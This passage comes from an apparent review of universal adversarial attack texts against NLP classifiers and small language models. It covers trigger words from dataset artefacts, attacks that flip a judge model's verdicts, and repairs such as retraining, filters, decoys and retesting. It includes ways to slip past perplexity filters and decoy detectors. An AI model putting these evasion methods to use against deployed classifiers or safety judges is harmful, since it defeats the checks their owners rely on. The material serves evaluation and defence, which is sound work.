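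A test that starts from the data instead of the attack gives stronger evidence. Without any search, Wallace and colleagues took the words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the "contradiction" label and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. One model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no" and to 1.5% with "tv". The "tv" result is clearer evidence of model error, because adding "tv" is very unlikely to change the correct answer, while adding "no" might.

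The attacks rarely pushed models towards "entailment". On contradiction pairs, the five strongest attack words raised the share that one model labelled neutral from 10% to between 29% and 36%, while the share it labelled entailment fell. Only five of the ten words found for "entailment" were above the 95th percentile for that label. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A fixed attack text can't exploit this because it can't repeat words from every premise. They didn't test this explanation, but it could be tested with a rewriting rule that copies words from each premise into the hypothesis.

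Longer attack texts do lower accuracy on contradiction pairs. Song and colleagues cut it from 79.8% to 26.8% with eight words. They report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the wrong answers were "neutral" or "entailment".

Artefacts can also come from the way a dataset was collected. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked news classifiers to make them choose "business". The words their search found included "hellip", a remnant of the HTML code for an ellipsis, which occurred 80 times in the training data, always in business articles. They also included "Spitzer", the name of a New York attorney general who investigated Wall Street, which occurred 238 times, 220 of them in business news.

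A rare word's link to a class may be a coincidence. In the film reviews that Li and colleagues used, all 11 occurrences of the attack word "appears" were in one class. If the two classes are equally common, the chance of this happening for a given word is about 1 in 1,000, but the vocabulary has more than 17,000 words, so a few will probably be this one-sided by accident. The model may still have learned the coincidence, in which case the attack shows that it overfitted to a small dataset.

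### Reading comprehension

In their attacks on reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues chose an answer, surrounded it with other words, and put this text before the paragraph. The table shows how often the model they attacked returned the chosen answer for several versions of the text.

| Version of the attack text | Why | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 31.6% | 34.4% | 39.4% | 42.9% |
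| Chosen answer alone | 0.6% | 13.8% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| Other words shuffled, average of ten | 1.7% | 27.8% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Other words shuffled, best of ten | 6.5% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 40.8% |
| Full text after the paragraph | 37.4% | 13.5% | 13.9% | 31.6% |
| Other words chosen by PMI | 0.0% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 19.9% |

The chosen answer alone did much worse than the full text, so the surrounding words matter. Their order matters far more for some questions than others. The shuffled texts kept about 80% of the success on average for "who" and "where" questions, but lost nearly all of it for "why" questions. The "why" text has "because" just before the answer, and shuffling usually separates them.

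The surrounding words also work with other answers. When Wallace and colleagues put a different city in the "where" text, the attack succeeded on 49.2% of questions, compared with 43% to 47% with the original city.

Removing everything from the questions except the question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", raised the attack's success rate to 100% on "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% on "why" questions. The model therefore gives an answer that fits the question word when the question contains nothing else. But the attack failed more than half the time on complete questions, so the rest of the question also influences the model.

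Artefacts explain less of the attack's success on question answering than on SNLI. Wallace and colleagues computed the PMI between each question word and the four tokens on either side of the correct answers. For "why" questions, "because" ranked highest among the words before the answer, but some of the other attack words never occurred in those positions. They also built 20 attack texts per question type from the ten highest-ranked words. Except on "who" questions, even the best of these did only slightly better than the attacker's chosen answer alone. The model relies on nearby words in a way that simple counts don't capture.

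### A model that always gives the same answer

A large drop in accuracy can also come from a model that was not doing the task even before the attack. Soor and colleagues tested their attack texts on several small language models, including Phi-1.5, using 128 test pairs per task. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, Phi-1.5's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.27 (from 93 correct answers to 35). On the inference task RTE, it fell from 0.57 to 0.43 (from 73 to 55). On both tasks, the correct answers before and after the attack add up to exactly 128, so the accuracy after the attack is one minus the accuracy before it.

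The simplest explanation is that Phi-1.5 always gave one label before the attack and always gave the other one after it. This is an inference from the accuracies, since Soor and colleagues neither publish the confusion matrices nor discuss this possibility. Several other results fit it:

- TinyLlama, a different model, had the same initial accuracy on both tasks, 0.73 and 0.57. Two models that always choose the more common label would match in this way.
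- About two-thirds of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" would score close to 0.73 on a sample of 128.
- Attack texts of four, six and ten tokens all lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy by exactly the same amount.

The confusion matrix would settle the question. The table shows two invented confusion matrices for MRPC, each with 93 correct answers before the attack and 35 after it.

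| Scenario | Correct answer | "Yes" before | "No" before | "Yes" after | "No" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | Yes (93 pairs) | 93 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| | No (35 pairs) | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Answer depends on the pair | Yes (93 pairs) | 80 | 13 | 22 | 71 |
| | No (35 pairs) | 22 | 13 | 22 | 13 |

The second scenario is possible but less likely. A model that answers "no" to every pair gets 35 right. Because most pairs are paraphrases, changing an answer to "yes" is more likely to correct it than to make it wrong. A model with mixed answers would score 35 only if it answered "yes" at a higher rate for pairs that aren't paraphrases, as it does in the table.

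If the first scenario is right, Phi-1.5 showed no ability to recognise paraphrases in this test, so the attack didn't damage that ability. The attack shows only that a few irrelevant tokens can switch the model's default answer. The size of the drop in accuracy then depends on the mix of labels in the test set. With equal numbers of both labels, accuracy would have been 50% before and after the attack. Testers can correct for this by using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label. With two labels, it is 50% for any model that always gives the same answer.

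A model can also look robust because it gives the same answer every time. When the prompt included four worked examples, Phi-1.5 scored 0.69 on MRPC, and none of the three attack texts changed its accuracy. Soor and colleagues describe this as resistance to the attack. But TinyLlama also scored 0.69 with worked examples, so both models may have been answering "yes" every time, and the attack text may not have changed that.

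Phi-1.5 probably did lose a real ability on film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 42% with all three texts, and TinyLlama's fell from 45% to about the same level. This suggests that both models ended up giving every review the same label, which is correct for 42% of the reviews. If so, a model that always gives the same label can score at most 58%, so Phi-1.5 must have been telling some positive reviews from negative ones to score 71% before the attack.

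### A form of words that works on Jev

Liu and colleagues asked whether Jev follows their attack texts as instructions or reacts to particular words, regardless of what they ask for. They tested altered versions of the nine texts on held-out documents. The original texts flipped 46% of the documents in this second measurement.

| Version | Documents flipped, all datasets | Highest for one dataset |
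|---|---|---|
| Original text | 46% | 73% |
| Word "question" deleted | 4% | 27% |
| "No" or "false" replaced by its opposite | 3% | 27% |
| "No" or "false" deleted | 0% | 0% |
| "No" or "false" alone | 0% | 0% |
| Words shuffled | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the texts work as fixed patterns of words. The alterations alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because an instruction to answer "no" would also stop working if someone deleted "no" or scrambled the sentence. A better test would keep the meaning but change the words, and only deleting "question" comes close.

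The search also made the texts fragile, because its final trimming step left mostly words that each text needed to stay above 0.5. Many attacked documents were close to that threshold, so a small loss of strength would undo most flips. Reporting the average probability of the wrong answer for each version would show whether an alteration removes the effect or only weakens it.

The shuffling test used only one random order per text, so it could have missed an order that worked. If one order in ten worked, even nine random shuffles would all fail 39% of the time. Wallace and colleagues tried ten shuffles per text, and for "when" questions the best order was almost as good as the original, while the average was much worse.

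Two other experiments give better evidence against the idea that Jev follows instructions. In the first, Liu and colleagues added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to treat the text as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it. If Jev was obeying the text, this should have weakened the attack. The number of flipped documents rose from 122 to 155 out of 264. The warning cut flips from 42 to 7 on four datasets, but on the other five, flips rose from 80 to 148 out of 150.

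The attack texts for those five datasets all contain a second question, about the answer label itself. The warning includes the words "question", "label" and "output", which seem to complete this pattern. When Liu and colleagues deleted "question" from three of these attack texts, the texts no longer flipped any answers without the warning, but with it they still flipped the answers for 19 to 30 of the 30 documents in each dataset.

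The second experiment asked Jev the same thing in two ways, as a true-or-false statement and as a choice between "yes" and "no". The five texts found using the true-or-false version never changed the answer to the choice version, even though Jev received both versions with the same document. A new search using the choice version on two of the datasets found texts that flipped 37% of the choice answers but only 3% of the true-or-false answers. An instruction in the document should affect both. But on a dataset of very short questions, a text found using the choice version flipped at least 80% of the answers to both versions.

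Liu and colleagues suggest that Jev treats the added question as evidence about the statement it has to judge, and that the word "no" or "false" determines which way its judgement shifts. This explanation may not apply to other uses of Jev, because a text that shifted its judgements of AI agents' safety openly stated the desired verdict.

The transfer between tasks supports the view that the weakness lies in how Jev processes the request, not in its knowledge of any topic. The adversarial text found using full scientific papers flipped Jev's answers for at least 90% of documents in five other datasets, whose questions covered topics as different as sport and chemistry, but for only 50% in its own dataset.

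One possible reason is that the papers are long, and a text strong enough to affect them affects short documents more easily. The court decisions, which are also long, fit this idea, with 45% flipped. But six texts found on long emails flipped 74% of the other long emails and only 12% of the short, easy ones, so length alone can't explain both results.

In all these tests, the correct answer was "yes" and the attacker's target was "no". The attack texts may therefore push Jev towards "no" regardless of the document, much as Phi-1.5 seems to have switched to a single answer. A tester can check this by reversing the question, for example by asking whether a sports article is about something other than sport, so that the correct answer is "no". If the answer stays "no" when the attack text is added, the text probably pushes Jev towards "no" in general. If the answer changes to "yes", Jev has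 misjudged the topic.

### Weaknesses that models share

When an attack text works on several models, the cause may be something they share, such as training data or pretrained word embeddings. Li and colleagues studied the embeddings. They built small classifiers with three kinds of network and gave each one embeddings from GloVe, FastText or BERT, which they kept frozen during training. They measured transfer by dividing a text's success rate on a new model by the success rate of a direct attack on that model. A value of 1 means that the transferred text works as well as one made for the new model.

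On restaurant and business reviews, a text found on an LSTM with FastText embeddings scored 0.8 on a different kind of network with the same embeddings, but only 0.2 on another LSTM with GloVe embeddings. On film reviews, the choice between GloVe and FastText made little difference, and texts found on models with one scored 0.7 to 1 on models with the other. Texts found with either scored 0.12 or less on film-review models with BERT embeddings. On restaurant and business reviews, they scored up to 0.44 on an LSTM with BERT embeddings but below 0.1 on the other two kinds of network.

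Yuan and colleagues compared 63 models and found that architecture mattered more than embeddings, but they studied attacks on single texts, so the studies aren't directly comparable. A fixed attack text depends on how a model represents the same few words every time, so shared embeddings may matter more for it than for edits that vary with each input. BERT also splits text differently from the other two, and Yuan and colleagues found that this was the biggest obstacle to transfer.

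Pretrained embeddings can also make a model easier to attack. Li and colleagues tested a network with one layer of self-attention, which represents each word by combining information from all the words in the text. Without pretrained embeddings, the attack's success rate was 43% on film reviews and 15% on restaurant and business reviews. GloVe and FastText embeddings raised these rates to 100% and at least 97%, while BERT embeddings lowered them to 16% and 10%. The network without pretrained embeddings also seemed less dependent on artefacts, as none of the five words with the highest PMI fooled it, while each fooled the other two types of network at least 10% of the time. But these models are very small by current standards, and Li and colleagues call for tests on larger ones.

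Research on larger models suggests an explanation for universality. In 2025, research on chat models' safety training found that universal suffixes dominate the model's attention, so the rest of the prompt has less influence on the answer. If the same happens in classification, it would explain how one text can override thousands of different inputs. Checking this requires access to the model's internals, which a tester doesn't have with Jev.

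Li and colleagues also found evidence that the inputs used in the search matter little. They replaced the usual batches of reviews with a single review and ten slightly altered copies of its embeddings. On film reviews, 16 of the 21 attack words matched those from the full search, which suggests that the weakness comes from the model rather than the particular reviews. The overlap was only 2 of 6 words for news and 1 of 8 for restaurant and business reviews, perhaps because those models have much larger vocabularies and so more words with a similar effect.

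### Does nonsense reveal a real weakness?

Many attack texts look like nothing a person would write. Because a model learns from ordinary text, its output for a film review preceded by "zoning tapping fiennes" may reveal little about how it handles ordinary reviews. Those words are also rare in the training data, so the model had little chance to learn what they mean. The attack may therefore show only that the model behaves unpredictably on input far from what it normally receives.

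An attack can succeed without strange wording. Song and colleagues created attack texts that read more like English than those from an older method. Putting "combined energy efficiency" in front of negative film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them to 20.0%. In natural language inference, their eight-word phrases reduced accuracy to 0% on entailment pairs and 3.3% on neutral pairs, almost the same as with the older method.

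This reply has limits, because a phrase can be natural by itself and still be out of place. When raters compared phrases from the two methods by themselves, they preferred the newer ones in 78% of cases and the older ones in 11%, but when the phrases were placed before real inputs, the figures were 61% and 22%. For example, "combined energy efficiency" is an unusual way to begin a film review. The results on inference are also less convincing than those on sentiment. One of the phrases for neutral pairs was about a man who drowned, and a premise that doesn't mention this may no longer be neutral towards a hypothesis that includes the phrase.

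How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. For security, the attack only has to work on inputs that an attacker can send, even if ordinary users would never write them. For a claim about how the model handles ordinary text, the tester needs evidence from ordinary text, though the attack can suggest where to look. In the news data used by Li and colleagues, 18 of the 238 occurrences of "Spitzer" were outside business news. A tester could collect more non-business articles containing "Spitzer" and check whether the model labels them "business" more often than similar articles without the name. For SNLI, a tester could use entailment pairs whose hypotheses naturally contain "sleeping" or "nobody".

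If the model also makes more errors on sentences where the trigger word occurs naturally, the weakness affects ordinary users. If it doesn't, the weakness may appear only when the word is out of place. The 1.5% accuracy with "tv" in front of unrelated sentences doesn't show how the model handles normal sentences about television.

### What a tester can learn from labels alone

A tester can also study a model without attacking it. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, try to work out what the labels of an undocumented classifier mean when it returns only a label such as 0 or 1. The method has four main steps:

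1. A language model writes sentences around words from WordNet, a large dictionary of related words, and the classifier labels them.
2. A paraphrasing model turns each sentence into a vector, adds random noise and turns the result back into text. The program looks for the largest amount of noise at which the label stays the same in at least, say, 70% of cases.
3. The program selects sentences that tolerate a lot of noise, are typical of their label and differ from sentences with other labels.
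4. A language model suggests short descriptions of each label, and an inference model checks how many of the selected sentences entail each description.

Du and colleagues generated 100 new sentences in this way for each label of five classifiers. On average, the classifiers gave the expected label to 92.24% of the sentences. The descriptions were less reliable. For an emotion classifier, they included "joy", "anger" and "fear", which match the real labels. But for a spam filter, the method described spam as "irrationality, trustlessness" and legitimate messages as "brightness, cleanliness", which don't indicate the classifier's purpose.

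They also examined a real classifier that its developer had published without documentation. Sentences with label 0 tended to be negative and those with label 1 positive, so they concluded that the classifier detects sentiment. They compared its sentences with those of the five known classifiers. For label 0, the closest match was "very negative", with a similarity of 0.36, but legitimate messages from the spam filter were close behind at 0.31. The sentences themselves are better evidence than these scores, and nobody can check the conclusion without documentation.

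This kind of probing can show what a label usually means, which an attack text rarely does. But the second step uses random noise, while an attack searches for the worst case. A classifier can give the same label to nearly every paraphrase of a sentence and still change that label when someone adds one particular word. The 92% is therefore no evidence that the classifiers would resist an attack.

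A tester can combine PMI with an attack when the training data is secret. The tester has a language model write several thousand varied sentences, collects the target's labels for them, and computes the PMI between words and those labels. This substitutes for the fourth check and needs only label access. Words with a high PMI are good candidates for an attack, as "no" and "tv" were on SNLI. Some will simply describe the label, such as "goal" for sport, so the interesting ones are those with no sensible connection to it. A high PMI here shows that the model associates the word with the label, but not whether it learned the association from an artefact in its training data.

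## Repairing the model and testing it again

Someone who controls the model's weights can try to train a weakness out of it. A customer of a closed service can't do that, but can filter the inputs or change the prompt. Any of these repairs may stop the attack text the tester found but leave the model vulnerable to others.

### Retraining on attacked examples

To retrain a model, the owner adds the attack text to some of the training inputs, keeps their correct labels and continues training. The attacked inputs should cover every label. If the owner adds the text only to negative reviews, the model can learn a new shortcut and predict "negative" whenever the text appears.

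Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained a film review classifier in a loop. In each round, they searched for new attack texts against the current model, added them to the start of training reviews, and trained for up to five passes through the data. A run of 100 rounds took about two hours. The table shows accuracy on negative reviews, which the attack tries to make the model label positive.

| Training data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
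|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus attacked copies of 60% | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, plus attacked copies of all | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Attacked reviews only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

Even the best version mislabelled more than half of the attacked reviews. The table covers only negative reviews, so a model that had become more likely to answer "negative" would improve in both columns. Accuracy on positive reviews would show whether this happened. Many of the attack texts also contained words such as "captivating", so retraining may have taught the model to ignore words that matter in ordinary reviews.

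Kassem and Saad retrained five classifiers on paraphrases from their learned policy, after discarding those that scored below 0.5 for mutual implication. Accuracy on ordinary test sets rose in 19 of 23 comparisons, but only by half a point on average, and the changes ranged from −1.4 to +2.8 points. On attacked texts, each classifier's accuracy rose by 3 to 13 points but stayed below 50%.

Retraining can also sharply reduce accuracy. When Kassem and Saad retrained one classifier, RoBERTa-large, with paraphrases from either of two older attacks, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.7% to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. Human judges found that only 52% of one attack's paraphrases and 32% of the other's had kept their original sentiment, so many of the training labels were probably wrong. But the other four classifiers lost at most three percentage points on the same task, so training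 may simply have failed for RoBERTa-large.

Retraining works much better against attack texts made for single inputs. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) retrained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, while accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. But attackers who searched for longer still succeeded more often. On a spam task, when the owner doubled the computation used for retraining, an attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep the same success rate.

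### Attacks that the owner hasn't seen

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested whether repairs to Laya, an open typed decision model, carry over to new attacks. They wrote 13 families of attack, used four to build the defences and kept nine for testing. For retraining, they added 761 attacked examples to 2,818 ordinary ones. A control model received 761 unchanged copies instead, because extra training can alter a model's behaviour whatever the examples contain.

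Sentences from the unseen families that named the attacker's preferred answer succeeded on 33% of inputs against the control model and 3% against the retrained one. The success rate of unseen tricks with invisible or look-alike characters fell by only 3 percentage points, from about 35%. The retrained model's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 1.9 points lower than the control's, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.5.

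Other studies found similar limits. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a BERT spam filter trained on some attacks of one kind resisted unseen attacks of that kind almost as well as a filter trained on all of them. The gap was at most 2.3 points. This protection did not fully extend to attacks that change how characters are encoded. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training against gradient-guided token changes does not reliably help against inserted content.

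Protection also depends on where the attack text appears. Howe and colleagues trained their models on attack text added at the end of the input. The larger models kept most of their protection when the text came 90% of the way through the input, but no model was reliably protected when it came at the start.

### Filters

A filter for improbable text runs a separate language model over each input and blocks the input if its average cross-entropy per token is high. A short attack in a long document barely changes this average. Suppose ordinary text averages 3 per token and a ten-token attack averages 9. Adding the attack to a 15-token question raises the average from 3 to 5.4, but adding it to a 2,831-token paper raises it only to 3.02. The filter therefore has to score short stretches of text separately, which also makes it more likely to block unusual names and formulas.

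Attackers can get past such a filter by searching for fluent text. Howe and colleagues tested BEAST, a black-box attack that builds its text from tokens to which a small language model assigns high probability. It passed their filter on a random sample of inputs. When Arockiaraj and colleagues restricted their search to more fluent phrases, the attack lowered accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%, compared with 8.6% for the ordinary gradient search. The fluent search also kept more partial texts at each step, so the comparison isn't equal, but the restriction didn't stop the attack.

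Another kind of filter looks for features of known attacks. Khan and P wrote one that removes certain invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and deletes sentences containing suspicious phrases. It reduced the success rate of the injected sentences it was designed for from 23% to 6.5%, but only reduced the success rate of new sentences from 37% to 27%. It had no measurable effect on accuracy for ordinary inputs.

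They also tried to detect attacks by deleting the names of the answer options from the text and measuring how much the model's probabilities changed. This check ranked successful attacks with new sentences above the same inputs without an attack 95% of the time, but it did no better than chance on character tricks. They set the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate. On texts in other languages and with a new set of options, the false alarm rate was 8%, and the check caught about two-thirds of successful attacks.

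When attacks are rare, a false-alarm rate of 8% means that most flagged messages are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 messages contain a successful attack, the check would flag about 67 of them, along with about 8,000 harmless messages.

Sending uncertain answers to a person would not have helped much with Laya. On a fine-tuned version of the model, the median probability of the wrong answer was 0.97 in successful attacks using one family of new sentences. Human review might work better against the universal texts for Jev, which often left the probability close to 0.5, but an attacker could respond by running a longer search.

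### Planted decoys

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) proposed a defence against the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues. The defence plants a weakness as bait.

1. The owner chooses decoy words for each label, such as "queen gambit" for "positive".
2. They add these words to copies of negative reviews, label the copies "positive", and train the classifier on them along with the ordinary data. The decoy becomes such a strong attack text that a gradient search tends to end on it or on similar words.
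3. They train a small detector to recognise these words from the output of the classifier's last layer.

With five decoys per label, the detector caught 95% to 100% of attacked inputs across four datasets and three types of network. It wrongly flagged 0.1% to 11% of ordinary inputs, and the classifier's F1 on ordinary inputs changed by less than two points.

Detection became harder when the attacker ignored the 20 most promising words at each step of the search. A BERT sentiment classifier with one decoy per label caught 1.6% of attacked inputs, but 89% with five. If the attacker had access to the detector, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of decoys. A black-box search over a short list of harmless words might also miss the decoys, because they may not be on the list.

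Le and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one in which the owner attacks the model several times and trains a detector on the resulting texts. The simpler method detected at least 87% of attacked inputs on three datasets, but only 37% to 68% on the film reviews in SST. Le and colleagues suggest that SST contains more artefacts than a few attacks can find.

### Worked examples in the prompt

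Soor and colleagues conclude that putting four solved examples in the prompt partly protects a language model. The table shows how many percentage points their four-token attack text lowered accuracy by, without and with these examples. They found the text using Qwen2-1.5B.

| Task | Qwen2-1.5B, without | Qwen2-1.5B, with | Phi-1.5, without | Phi-1.5, with | TinyLlama, without | TinyLlama, with |
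|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | 30 | 29 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| RTE | 6 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| MRPC | 28 | 37 | 45 | 0 | 41 | 39 |
| BoolQ | 16 | 30 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| PIQA | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 15 | 25 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 12 |

On Qwen2-1.5B, the examples made the attack stronger on all five tasks. They also strengthened the six-token text on all five tasks and the ten-token text on four. On SST-2, the examples also lowered accuracy from 91% to 76% when there was no attack. Under attack, the model therefore got about 74% of reviews right without examples and 46% with them.

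With examples, the drops for SST-2 and BoolQ on Qwen2-1.5B match to three decimal places for each of the three attack texts, so one row may be a copying error. The results on the other three tasks still contradict the conclusion that examples protect this model.

Phi-1.5 does seem to benefit from examples in the prompt, but mostly on MRPC, where it may have answered "yes" to every pair with or without the attack text. On the other datasets, its average drop was 11 points without examples and 9 with them. Soor and colleagues also used the same attack texts for both kinds of prompt, so their results don't show how well an attacker could do by searching for texts that work against prompts with examples.

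### Searching again

Testing a repaired model with the old attack text shows only whether that text still works. If the owner retrained the model on that text, a low success rate is unsurprising. An attacker can still search for a new text, which is how Liu and colleagues succeeded against Jev after well-known phrases had failed.

Letting an attacker choose from even a small set of new attack strings can greatly increase the success rate. On the retrained version of Laya, the new strings that Khan and P tested succeeded 5% of the time on average, but the success rate was 58% when the attacker could try 34 of them on each input and keep the best. With their filter in front of a model without this retraining, the same change raised the rate from 18% to 84%.

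The second test should repeat the whole search on the repaired model, with the same method, word list and query budget as the first. A smaller budget could make a useless repair look effective. Both the search and the final measurement should use new inputs, because the owner may have retrained the model on the old ones. If the repair includes a filter, the tester should attack the model and filter together and count a success only when the input passes the filter and the model answers wrongly.

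Suppose a tester uses 20,000 queries to a news classifier to find text A, which flips the classifier's predictions on 43% of 300 held-out articles. The owner retrains the classifier on articles that contain text A and have their correct labels. Text A then flips predictions on only 2% of 300 new articles. The tester uses another 20,000 queries on the repaired classifier and finds a different text, B, that flips its predictions.

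| Measurement on 300 new articles | Original classifier | Repaired classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped by text A | 43% | 2% |
| Flipped by text B | 31% | 35% |
| Accuracy without attack | 92% | 91% |

The repair removed about 95% of A's effect, but the best text the tester could find with the same budget was only 8 points weaker than before. If the two success rates come from separate sets of 300 articles, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 0 to 16 points. This interval doesn't include the variation between searches, so the tester should run several searches on each classifier. Text B also works on the original classifier, which suggests that retraining didn't create most of this weakness and that the first search found A instead.

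A classifier retrained on the same number of unchanged articles would be a useful control. Some attack texts stop working when a single word changes, so almost any further training might make A fail. If A also fails on the control, its failure on the repaired classifier is little evidence that training on the attacked examples helped.

The owner can add B to the training data and repeat the process, as Howe and colleagues did with new attacks in every round. After each round, the tester needs to run a fresh search to measure progress. If that search finds nothing, the tester can repeat it with double the budget, then move the attack text to the start of the input and try different kinds of edits.
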